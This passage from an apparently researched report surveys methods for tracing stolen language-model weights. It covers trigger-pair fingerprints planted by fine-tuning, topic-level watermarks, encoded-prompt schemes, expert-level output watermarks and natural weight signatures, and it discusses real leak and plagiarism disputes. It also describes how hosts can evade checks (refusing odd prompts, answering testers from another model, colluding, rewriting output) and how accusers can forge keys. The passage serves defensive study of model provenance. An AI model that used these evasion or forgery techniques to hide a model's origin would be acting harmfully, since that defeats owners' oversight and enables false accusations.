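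The scheme has no defence against collusion. Zhao and colleagues assume that clients neither know about the marks nor cooperate, but two clients who compared their embeddings would find differences only at their own trigger words. The marks are also poorly hidden when joint training starts from a public model, as it did in these tests, because a single client could compare its embeddings with the published ones.

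## How can a stolen model be recognised when its weights are hidden?

A thief who sells access to a stolen model over the internet does not have to reveal the weights, so the owner cannot use watermarks that must be read from them. If the thief uses the model only in private, outsiders do not see its answers either, and the owner has no way to recognise it.

An owner who can sign up for the suspect service can query it and look for answers that only the stolen model would give. PPMoE's black-box check works this way, but only for mixture-of-experts models. If the thief refuses the owner access, the owner may still find text that the model has written and check it for a signal.

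### Ordinary questions with unusual answers

The owner adds trigger fingerprints by fine-tuning the model on secret pairs, each containing a prompt, called the key, and a response. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) tried to fit as many pairs as possible into one model. Their keys are 16-token passages of ordinary English written by another language model. Some earlier schemes used strings of random tokens, which a model can learn with little harm to its other abilities. However, the host (whoever runs the suspect service) can recognise these strings as gibberish and refuse to answer.

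If the owner trains the model to give random answers to ordinary questions, the new answers conflict with its earlier training and its general performance falls. Nasery and colleagues therefore choose answers that the model could already give but rarely does. They rank the possible next tokens from most to least likely, go down the list until the probabilities add up to 80%, and pick one of the next three tokens at random. For example, a model would normally name Germany's official language as "German", and the fingerprint might use "Deutsch" instead. The chosen token had an average probability of 1.4% in the unmarked model.

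As precautions, they also mixed text from the original model into the training data and, after every step, moved the weights three quarters of the way back to their original values. The table shows the results of putting 1,024 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the share of fingerprints that still worked after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers.

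| Responses | Precautions | Average benchmark score | Fingerprints that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 40% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 9% |
| Possible but unusual | No | 58.0 | 97% |
| Possible but unusual | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The precautions protect the model's performance but make the fingerprints more likely to be lost in fine-tuning. With the precautions, the model could hold 24,576 fingerprints without a significant loss of performance, while fingerprints with random responses did noticeable damage beyond 256. When the model held 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% remained after the fine-tuning.

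The owner does not need all of them to survive. An unrelated model has no way of knowing which of the three tokens the owner picked, so on average it matches at most a third of the responses. If the owner tests $M$ keys and claims the model when more than $m$ responses match, the chance of a false claim is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m - \frac{M}{3}\right)^2\right)$$

With 100 keys and 60 matches, this is less than one in a million. With ten keys and six matches, it is 24%, so a few odd answers prove little.

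The owner needs many keys because each check may reveal the ones it uses. The host sees every question, and if the owner presents the result as evidence, other hosts can learn to block those questions too. Nasery and colleagues assume the worst case, in which a key becomes public and useless after one test. At 100 keys per check, 8,192 keys would last about 80 checks.

The owner can tell copies apart by giving each one a different selection of keys. But if no two copies shared a key, dishonest recipients could run their copies side by side and avoid answering any question on which the copies differed. Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each key to each copy at random, so that any small group of copies shares some keys. With 2,048 copies and three colluders, they needed about 2,048 keys to identify a colluder almost every time, with each key having a 24.3% chance of going into any given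 copy. All three colluders would then share about 29 keys, and an innocent recipient's copy would contain only about seven of those.

This works only if the colluders give the answer that all their copies agree on. The number of keys required by the proof rises about 20-fold from two colluders to three and 25-fold from three to four, much faster than the length of a Tardos code. But running several copies for every question multiplies the colluders' computing costs, which should keep such groups small.

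### Conflicting results on durability

It is unclear how long these fingerprints last in practice. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) put up to 1,024 of them into each of three models, then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca. Afterwards, they could not detect the fingerprints in any of the three. One was a version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model for which Nasery and colleagues report 77% survival.

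One difference is that Gloaguen and colleagues used models that already followed instructions, while Nasery and colleagues used the base version. They also measured success differently, but that does not explain the gap, because a survival rate of 77% would pass almost any reasonable threshold. Even without fine-tuning, a standing instruction to acknowledge the user's question hid the fingerprints in two of the three models, probably because a one-token response has to come at the very start of the answer. Gloaguen and colleagues were comparing a competing method with their own, so an independent test would be useful. Until then, an owner should not rely on the higher figures.

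### A signal spread over a whole subject

Gloaguen and colleagues replace the secret questions with a whole subject, and the fixed answers with a statistical preference. Their main tests use French as the subject.

A common watermark for generated text uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before the model writes each token. The software that runs the model then makes the green ones a little more likely. Readers do not usually notice, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens. A thief who runs stolen weights with different software escapes this watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore train the model itself to prefer green tokens in French, while a second term in the training keeps its behaviour on other subjects close to the original.

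To check a service, the owner sends 1,000 French questions, joins the answers together and compares the share of green tokens with the share expected by chance. Apart from a correction to the variance, the score is

$$Z = \frac{\hat{\gamma} - \gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/n}}$$

where $\hat{\gamma}$ is the share of green tokens in the answers, $\gamma$ the share expected by chance and $n$ the number of tokens. Suppose that a quarter of the tokens should be green and that retraining has weakened the mark until the share is only 26%. In one answer of 200 tokens, the score is about 0.3, which could easily be chance. In 1,000 such answers it is about 10, which could not. The owner can therefore make up for a weak mark by asking more questions.

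Gloaguen and colleagues detected their mark in all 30 scenarios they tested, on models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and never in the unmarked models. The scenarios included storing the weights in 4 bits, removing half of them, fine-tuning the model, and translating its answers into Chinese and back. The mark also survived fine-tuning on French conversations and an instruction to reply only in English. Average benchmark scores fell by no more than a point, although the smallest model's programming score dropped from 37 to 31. All of the tested changes are milder than Brown and colleagues' compression and repair.

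The method also depends on keeping the subject secret. A host who knew the subject could refuse every question in French, but would lose French-speaking customers. The tests used one mark per model, so they show whether a service runs the owner's model but not whose copy it is.

### A host who works against the test

Besides retraining the model, a host who knows about fingerprints can filter out suspicious questions, alter the answers, or pass a revealed key to others, who then train their copies to forget it. *iSeal*, by Xiong, Wu and colleagues, presents a scheme designed for use against such a host.

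In iSeal, a registration authority gives the owner a secret key of 32 hexadecimal digits and a set of ordinary texts. The key determines an encoder, a small separate network that turns each text into an unreadable string. The owner fine-tunes the model to turn the strings back into the texts. The encoder is not part of the model, so a thief who has all the weights does not have the encoder.

In a dispute, a trusted judge encodes one of the texts, sends the encoded string to the suspect service and compares the answer with the original text. The judge uses a different text each time, so earlier checks do not reveal the next one. The host cannot defeat the check by changing a few words, because the answer only has to be similar to the original and includes a Reed–Solomon error-correcting code.

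Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models with up to 13 billion weights and report that the check succeeded every time, even after they tried to make the models unlearn a revealed pair and altered the answers by deleting words, swapping in synonyms and paraphrasing. Two earlier trigger schemes often failed under the same treatment. Strings made with a wrong key never passed the check, which gives some protection against false claims.

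The loss in performance varies more between models than Xiong and colleagues suggest when they call it minimal. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, Llama 2 13B lost one percentage point, but Llama 2 7B lost three and Mistral 7B fell from 64% to 55%. Owners of leading models would be unlikely to accept a nine-point loss.

iSeal also gives up the advantage of natural questions. A string of hexadecimal digits does not look like something a customer would ask, so a host could refuse it, just as with other random keys. The security argument covers only a limited number of revealed pairs and treats the encoder as a linear function, which someone could in general work out from enough examples. The judge should therefore use the encoder sparingly.

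A host who suspects that a customer is testing for a stolen model could also answer that customer from a different, lawfully obtained model. The methods described so far would then find nothing, so the owner has to appear to be an ordinary customer or rely on text the service wrote for other people.

### Finding the mark in published text

Watermarking of Experts needs only text that the suspect model has already produced. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes the method, which is designed for mixture-of-experts models. A secret seed selects a quarter of the vocabulary as green tokens and one expert in each of three later layers. The owner trains only those three experts to make green tokens more likely whenever the router sends a token through them. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the three experts are hidden among 1,020 candidates.

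To examine a text, the owner runs it through the marked model and notes where the router chooses a secret expert. The owner then counts how often the next token is green. Some texts contain many green tokens by coincidence, so the owner also uses the unmarked model to calculate how many to expect. If $H$ is the number of green tokens and $\mu_t$ is the unmarked model's probability of a green token at position $t$, the score is

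$$Z = \frac{H - \sum_t \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mu_t(1-\mu_t)}}$$

If the unmarked model has a 25% chance of producing a green token (one the watermark favours) at each of 100 tested positions, about 25 green tokens would be expected without a watermark. Finding 40 gives a score of about 3.5 standard deviations above that. The owner sets the detection threshold using scores from four kinds of innocent text: human writing, text from the unmarked model, text from a different model family, and text from a harmlessly fine-tuned relative.

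Across eight models, te Lintelo and colleagues detected 92.5% of marked texts of 300 tokens but only about half of those of 100 tokens, using a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts. Average benchmark accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points, but the text became 14% harder for another model to predict, which suggests that the mark affects the wording.

A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for searching the internet. If 100 out of 100,000 texts came from the stolen model, the owner would flag about 92 of them but also about 1,000 texts from other sources. The method is more useful when the owner already suspects a particular service or website and can combine evidence from many of its texts.

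They tested what a thief could do to the mark on two of the models:

| What the thief does | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|
| Runs the model unchanged | 92–95% |
| Stores the weights in 4 bits | 86–90% |
| Fine-tunes the model for 1,000 steps | 60–66% |
| Has another model rewrite every text | 35–57% |
| Trains a new model on the stolen model's output | 79–81% |

Disabling every candidate expert removed the watermark but lowered the model's accuracy by five to six points. A thief who also had the unmarked weights could find the three experts by comparing the two sets of weights, so the unmarked weights have to stay private.

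This watermark appears in the model's text as well as its weights, so, unlike a mark that exists only in the weights, it can pass to a new model trained on that text. A version of Llama 3 8B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, picked up the preference for green tokens from about 20 million tokens of marked text. In a control test, models trained on unmarked output triggered the detector only 1.3–1.4% of the time.

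Output watermarks do not always pass to models trained on the watermarked output. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) watermarked the output of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and trained two small models on its answers. The watermarked model scored 6.9, above the detection threshold of 4, but both small models scored about −0.2. The small models had learned only to grade and rank other models' answers, so they may have seen too little ordinary prose to pick up the watermark. An owner who finds no watermark therefore cannot rule out distillation.

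### Traits that nobody added

Unlike all the methods above, natural fingerprints do not require the owner to prepare the model before it leaks, so the owner can use them even if the thief took an unmarked master copy.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* describes a natural fingerprint in a model's output probabilities. Just before its last layer, a typical language model rescales its internal list of numbers to a standard size. If the list had only two numbers, every rescaled list would be a point on a circle. The last layer would then stretch the circle into an ellipse whose shape depends on the model's weights.

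Suppose one model stretches a circle of radius 1 by 3 horizontally and by 2 vertically. Each of its outputs $(x, y)$ then satisfies

$$\frac{x^2}{9} + \frac{y^2}{4} = 1$$

The output (1.8, 1.6) fits, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For a model that stretches by 4 and 1, the sum would be 2.76, so the output cannot have come from that model. The ellipses of real models have far more dimensions, but the check works the same way.

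The check needs only one output, and it can be done without the question that produced that output or the model's full weights. The signature is also hard to fake, because producing probabilities that lie on the right ellipse is practically infeasible without the weights. The owner can calculate the ellipse directly from the weights, while a new technique for working it out from outputs succeeds only on small models.

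But checking the signature requires detailed probabilities for the possible next tokens, and a thief who sells ordinary answers has no reason to publish them. Further training that changes the last layer would also change the ellipse. The signature is therefore better suited to confirming that an output came from a cooperative service than to identifying a stolen model.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces GhostSpec, a method that compares weights directly. It cannot examine a closed service, but it can help if a suspect model appears on a public site under another name. For each layer, it multiplies the query weights by the key weights and the value weights by the output weights. These products stay the same if someone transforms the attention weights without changing what attention computes. GhostSpec then calculates each product's singular values, which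 measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each of its main directions. Fine-tuning changes the largest singular values little.

In a preliminary test on the separate matrices, the average distance between Llama 2 7B and its fine-tuned descendants was 0.0002, compared with 0.0183 for unrelated models. GhostSpec can also match layers between models of different depths, so it can recognise a model after someone has removed or added layers.

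Wang and colleagues tested two versions of GhostSpec on 55 pairs of models. The better one reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means no missed relatives and no false matches. This score is somewhat inflated because it uses the cut-off that worked best on those same pairs. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, a descendant of Llama 2 7B scored 0.97 even after the removal of 70% of its weights and some retraining. A much smaller model cut down from Llama 2 7B scored 0.89, while the unrelated OPT-6.7B scored 0.50, so the choice of cut-off matters.

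Neither natural fingerprint can show which of several identical copies leaked, because identical weights give the same ellipse and singular values. Giving each copy a different function-preserving transformation would not help, because this would change neither the ellipse nor GhostSpec's products. GhostSpec also has to ignore small differences in the weights to recognise a model after fine-tuning. Its score does not depend on the order in which two models are compared, so the owner needs other evidence to show which is the original.

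### Comparing the methods

In the table, "family" means the suspect is related to the owner's model, "model" means it is the owner's model or a modified version of it, and "copy" means the owner can tell which recipient's or server's copy the suspect came from.

| Method | What the owner needs | What a match shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-spectrum mark | The weights | Copy | Unreadable if the thief keeps the weights private |
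| PPMoE's black-box check | Answers to 128 questions | Copy | Works only on mixture-of-experts models |
| Trigger fingerprints | Answers to perhaps 100 secret questions | Copy, if each has its own selection of keys | Each check may use up its keys, and fine-tuning may erase the rest |
| Watermark on one subject | Answers to about 1,000 questions | Model | A host who knows the subject can block it |
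| iSeal | Answers to a trusted judge's encoded prompts | Model | A host can refuse unreadable prompts |
| Watermarking of Experts | About 300 tokens of text | Model | Rewriting the text hides much of the signal |
| Ellipse signature | Detailed output probabilities | Model | A thief need not reveal them |
| GhostSpec | The weights | Family | Cannot tell copies apart or show which model came first |

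## What have real leaks shown, and what would count as proof?

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on copies that they marked and damaged themselves. Real leaks are messier, and in the best-known one, a stray download link pointed to the leaker rather than anything in the weights.

### Two leaks through approved recipients

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers it approved case by case. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, according to a letter to Meta from the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). A user called "llamanon" had posted the files on the message board 4chan. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, the leaker carelessly included a unique identifier that Meta used for tracking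 down leakers.

The identifier seems to have been a personal download link. A developer known as shawwn told The Verge in March 2023 that the link was among the torrent's files and could still be used to download LLaMA directly from Meta's servers. Meta disabled the link within two hours of shawwn telling others about it. Shawwn thought Meta could find the leaker by looking up the link in its list of recipients, but was guessing about how the approval system worked.

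Meta did not deny the leak. It said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", as Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported, and asked for the removal of at least one copy posted online. In June 2023 the senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and what safeguards it had used. None of these accounts identifies the leaker or shows whether Meta ever did.

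If the leaker had left out that one file, the torrent would have offered no such lead unless each researcher's weights carried a different mark. But such a mark would not have identified the people who, like shawwn, downloaded LLaMA through the link. They all received it under the leaker's identity, so if Meta had marked each download with the recipient's number, all their copies would have carried the same number.

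The second leak did involve a watermark. In late January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users suspected that it came from the French company Mistral, because it used Mistral's prompt format and performed unusually well. VentureBeat then reported that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and described the leaked copy as "quantised (and watermarked)".

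Mensch did not say that the watermark had identified anyone, nor did he say what kind of mark it was or whether each customer's copy had a different one. Mistral had made the model to start work with a few selected customers, so delivery records or an admission by the customer might have been enough to identify which customer it was. Unless each employee had a separately marked copy, something other than the mark must have led to the employee.

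Mensch suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution", and did not publicly demand the model's removal. In the *Might consider attribution* thread, one user asked whether quantisation had defeated the watermark, and another replied that Mistral itself had given partners a quantised version. Neither user spoke for the company. Liu and colleagues cite both leaks as reasons to give every licensee a different mark. Their argument is fair, but such a mark is not known to have worked in either case.

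In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, and said it was investigating a claim of access through a vendor's systems. Using a model through someone else's access does not require a copy of the weights, so a mark in the weights would not help trace the users. A security executive told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which in his view made a leak nearly inevitable.

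### Accusations based on resemblance

Several other disputes concern models whose weights are public. In these disputes the accuser has no planted mark to look for, so they have to rely on natural fingerprints.

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) presented the evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They measured how widely the weights are spread in each of the four attention matrices, layer by layer. This gives four curves per model, and two models count as similar if their curves rise and fall together. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models tested scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also showed that models with a documented parent keep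 nearly the same curves as the parent, even after conversion from an ordinary model to a mixture of experts. The accusers also had evidence from Huawei's code, in which zhangxinyue (2025) reported finding a Qwen copyright notice.

Huawei's research division denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). Huawei also said it had properly licensed and labelled the open-source parts of its code (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). Reused open-source code could explain the copyright notice without any copying of weights. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir write in *modelDNA* (2026) that no neutral party could rerun the numbers.

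Later results weaken the statistical case. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) applied the same measure to 27 pairs of models trained independently by different organisations. More than half scored above 0.7, and at least five scored as high as Pangu and Qwen. The last column shows their scores on AWM, another fingerprint, which compares the attention matrices themselves.

| Independently trained pair | Correlation of the curves | AWM |
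|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.956 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | 0.952 | 0.006 |
| Yi 6B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.933 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B | 0.931 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B and Mistral 7B | 0.928 | 0.005 |

If unrelated pairs reach 0.927 about one time in five, that score is at most about five times as likely for a copied model as for an independent one. It should raise a 5% suspicion of Huawei to at most about 22%. This figure is rough, because the sample of unrelated pairs is small and its models are smaller than Qwen2.5-14B. The score does not clear Huawei either, since a copied model would probably score high too. AWM gives high scores to models with a common base and would have been a useful second test, although very long retraining might also lower its score.

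A similar accusation in South Korea ended within a week because the accused company showed its training records. On 1 January 2026, the head of another startup claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was taking part in a government project that required models trained from scratch. The evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside a model, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The next day, Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reported that its chief executive called the similarity a statistical illusion. Newsspace (2026) reported that the accuser apologised and admitted that LayerNorm similarity alone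 could not support the conclusion.

Cosine similarity, a common measure that compares the directions of two lists of numbers, can easily produce such an illusion. The lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 98% because all the numbers are positive and close to 1. Their correlation, which compares only how the numbers vary around each list's average, is −0.5.

This makes a claim against another participant, Naver, harder to dismiss. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* reports that the part of Naver's model that processes images matched Alibaba's with a cosine similarity above 99.5% and a correlation above 98.9%. But Alibaba had published its weights, so the argument was about what "from scratch" means, not theft. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, saw the Upstage episode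 as raising a wider problem of how to manage scrutiny of national AI projects.

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 the team behind Llama3-V acknowledged using MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without credit and withdrew its model. That admission and Upstage's training history did more to settle the disputes than any similarity score. A copied model has no training history of its own that leads from random weights to the finished model, so an honest developer who is willing to show checkpoints can offer good evidence that it did not copy.

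Accusations of distillation need different evidence again, because comparing weights cannot detect it, as Bin Adil and Aamir point out.

### What a matching mark proves

Suppose a leaked model contains the 128-bit payload that the owner gave to customer 417. The chance that random bits would match that payload is 1 in $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. It is tempting to read this as the chance that the customer is innocent. But it only rules out coincidence, and there are other ways for an innocent customer's number to end up in a leaked model. If each of them is unlikely, the chance of wrongly accusing the customer of a deliberate leak is roughly

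$$P_{\text{wrong}} \approx P_{\text{coincidence}} + P_{\text{bad record}} + P_{\text{theft}} + P_{\text{planted}}$$

where the last three terms are the chances, given the match, that the owner recorded the wrong customer, that an outsider stole the customer's copy, and that someone else made a copy with the customer's mark. Suppose these are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 20 and 1 in 500. The total is then 5.3%, or about one wrong accusation in 19. These figures are invented, but a longer payload would not reduce any of the three.

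Each step from the mark to a person needs more evidence.

| Claim | What it needs besides the mark |
|---|---|
| The model came from the owner's weights | A key that the owner fixed before the dispute |
| It came from copy 417 | A reliable record of which payload went into which copy |
| The copy leaked from customer 417 | Grounds for ruling out other holders and planted copies |
| A particular employee leaked it | Access logs, messages or an admission |

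Coincidence does matter for fingerprints, which are much less precise than a 128-bit payload. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) recognises models by how often they give each possible one-token answer. In a test on 165 models available online, at the setting where both error rates were equal, the method rejected 7.3% of true matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. Someone who compared one suspect with the other 164 models at that setting should therefore expect about 12 false matches.

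The match between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an open Qwen model is much closer and so is stronger evidence. The distance between them was 0.141, almost the same as the median distance of 0.140 between two samples of the same model. This is a good reason to ask Writer for its records, but it is not proof. The method has pointed to the wrong family before, when it placed an Nvidia model with a documented Llama base closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

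### Keys made up after the fact

A dishonest accuser does not have to wait for a coincidence. A forged key for a spread-spectrum mark, made by fitting the secret signs to an unmarked model's weights, can look almost random. If a share $f$ of the invented signs agree with the weights' own signs, the signed total comes to about $(2f-1) \times 0.8\,\sigma R$, where $R$ is the number of weights and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. To match the sixfold margin of a genuine mark in Brown and colleagues' design, the forger needs

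$$(2f - 1) \times 0.8\,\sigma R = 6\,\sigma\sqrt{R}$$

For 100,000 weights, $f$ is 51.2%. Random signs would agree 50% of the time, so the forger has to change only a small fraction of them. A judge who saw only the weights and the signs could not tell the invented key from a genuine one.

Natural fingerprints can be open to the same trick if the accuser chooses the inputs. *SELF* (2025) demonstrates this on HuRef, a method that calculates a fingerprint from a model's weights and the embeddings of some chosen tokens. By searching for suitable inputs, the researchers made the fingerprint of Qwen1.5-7B closely resemble that of the unrelated Llama 2 7B, without changing either model. They propose a fingerprint that does not depend on inputs, but an accuser can still try a dozen measures and publish only the highest score.

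### Fixing the evidence in advance

Before distributing any copies of a model, its owner can deposit a hash of the watermark key with a third party, to counter any later suspicion that the key was invented. A forger would have had to register a key before seeing the other model's weights, and so could not have fitted the key to them.

The hash also has to cover the payload, the rule for reading it and the pass mark. Random bits meet Zhang and colleagues' pass mark about once in 290 tries. Even if the rules require the accuser to generate all the signs from a short seed, a forger who can pick the seed afterwards needs only a few hundred attempts. A forger could also register 290 seeds in advance, with a 63% chance that at least one works, and reveal only a working one. An examiner therefore has to know how many keys the accuser registered. Neither trick is feasible if there are 128 bits and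 all of them must match.

A date on a hash does not prove who owns the model, though, because a thief can add a real mark to stolen weights and register it. An owner who registered first has the earlier date, and only the thief's copy will contain both marks. An owner who never registered anything has a weaker case and would need training records like Upstage's.

A neutral examiner also has to read the watermark, usually from the suspect's weights. Liu and colleagues expect owners to obtain those weights through court orders or on the grey market. They call this common practice in commercial copyright disputes but cite no case. A key that leaks from the examiner could help others remove or forge the watermark, so owners would be wise to use different keys for different groups of copies and retire any key the examiner has seen.

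The accounts of these leaks and disputes include no court ruling on a watermark or fingerprint. The closest to an official hearing was Upstage's briefing, which government officials attended. The science minister later commented on the outcome, but there is no mention in the reports of the ministry testing the evidence itself. A model's owner therefore cannot learn from these accounts what error rate a judge would accept.

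When both models are public, a tool that anyone can run may do some of an examiner's work. Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA on the principle that a false accusation is the worst possible error. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion weights instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with 37 reference models. It reports a match only if the estimated probability is at least 90%, and calls anything between 50% and 90% suggestive but not conclusive. It prints each score alongside the scores that unrelated models get.

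In a test on 15 real models, modelDNA identified the parent in all 13 cases where it was among the candidates, and made no false match in 107 comparisons. Zero errors in 107 is compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the tool's probabilities to artificial examples, so a stated 90% may not be exactly right for real models. One of the tool's four signals is HonestAGI's measure. Bin Adil and Aamir repeat the range of 0.3 to 0.7 for it, which Chen and colleagues' results contradict. The tool's direct comparison of sampled weights looks much more decisive. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

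Tracing a leaked copy depends on the owner's register as much as on the mark. An owner who can edit the register after a leak can match the mark to any recipient. To prevent this, each recipient could sign a hash of the files on delivery, and the owner could lodge a hash of the whole register every day. The signature shows which copy the recipient got, but someone else may have had the same copy. Copies on the owner's servers have no recipient to sign for them, so the record has to be kept on a separate machine that an intruder on those servers cannot alter.

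### Framing someone with their own mark

None of these precautions stops an insider who has both the unmarked weights and the keys. That insider can make a perfect duplicate of customer 417's copy and leak it. The key would match the registered hash, the payload would be correct, and the files might even match the hash that the customer signed. Liu and colleagues assume that only the owner has the secret triggers and the original weights. This makes it hard for one licensee to frame another, but it doesn't protect licensees from the owner's staff, who can produce any licensee's copy in seconds.

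The owner can make this harder by dividing the work. One team could hold the unmarked weights and another the keys, and a machine that neither team controls alone could combine them and log every copy it makes. An outside body could run the machine, but that body would then need protection as strong as the owner's. Customers have good reason to ask for this arrangement before they accept a contract that makes them liable for any leaked copy containing their number.

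### Would tracing deter a thief?

To deter recipients, the owner has to tell them that their copies are traceable while keeping the method secret. An employee leaked miqu even though the copy had a watermark, but it is not public whether the employee knew about it.

For a thief who does know, the expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chances that the stolen weights come to light, that the owner can read the mark, and that the evidence convinces a court. Suppose a licensee faces a penalty of $10 million, the owner can read the mark 80% of the time, and a court accepts it half the time. A licensee who openly sells the model will almost certainly be noticed, so the expected penalty is about $4 million. If a licensee uses the model secretly, with a 2% chance that the weights come to light, the expected penalty is only $80,000. These figures are invented, but they show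 that tracing mainly discourages open resale and publication.

A foreign state that steals weights for its own use is in the same position as the secret user, and a contract penalty would not deter it. If the stolen weights surfaced, the mark would identify the server or customer that the state had broken into, not the state. Investigators would need other evidence to identify the state, such as the intruder's software, network records or intelligence reports. They would also have to persuade their own government to respond.

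The mark may still limit what the state does with the model. If the state passes the weights to companies that sell services based on them, more copies exist and more people handle them, so the owner is more likely to obtain a copy to examine. To avoid this, the state has to keep the model to itself or spend time and computing power trying to remove a mark it may not be able to find.
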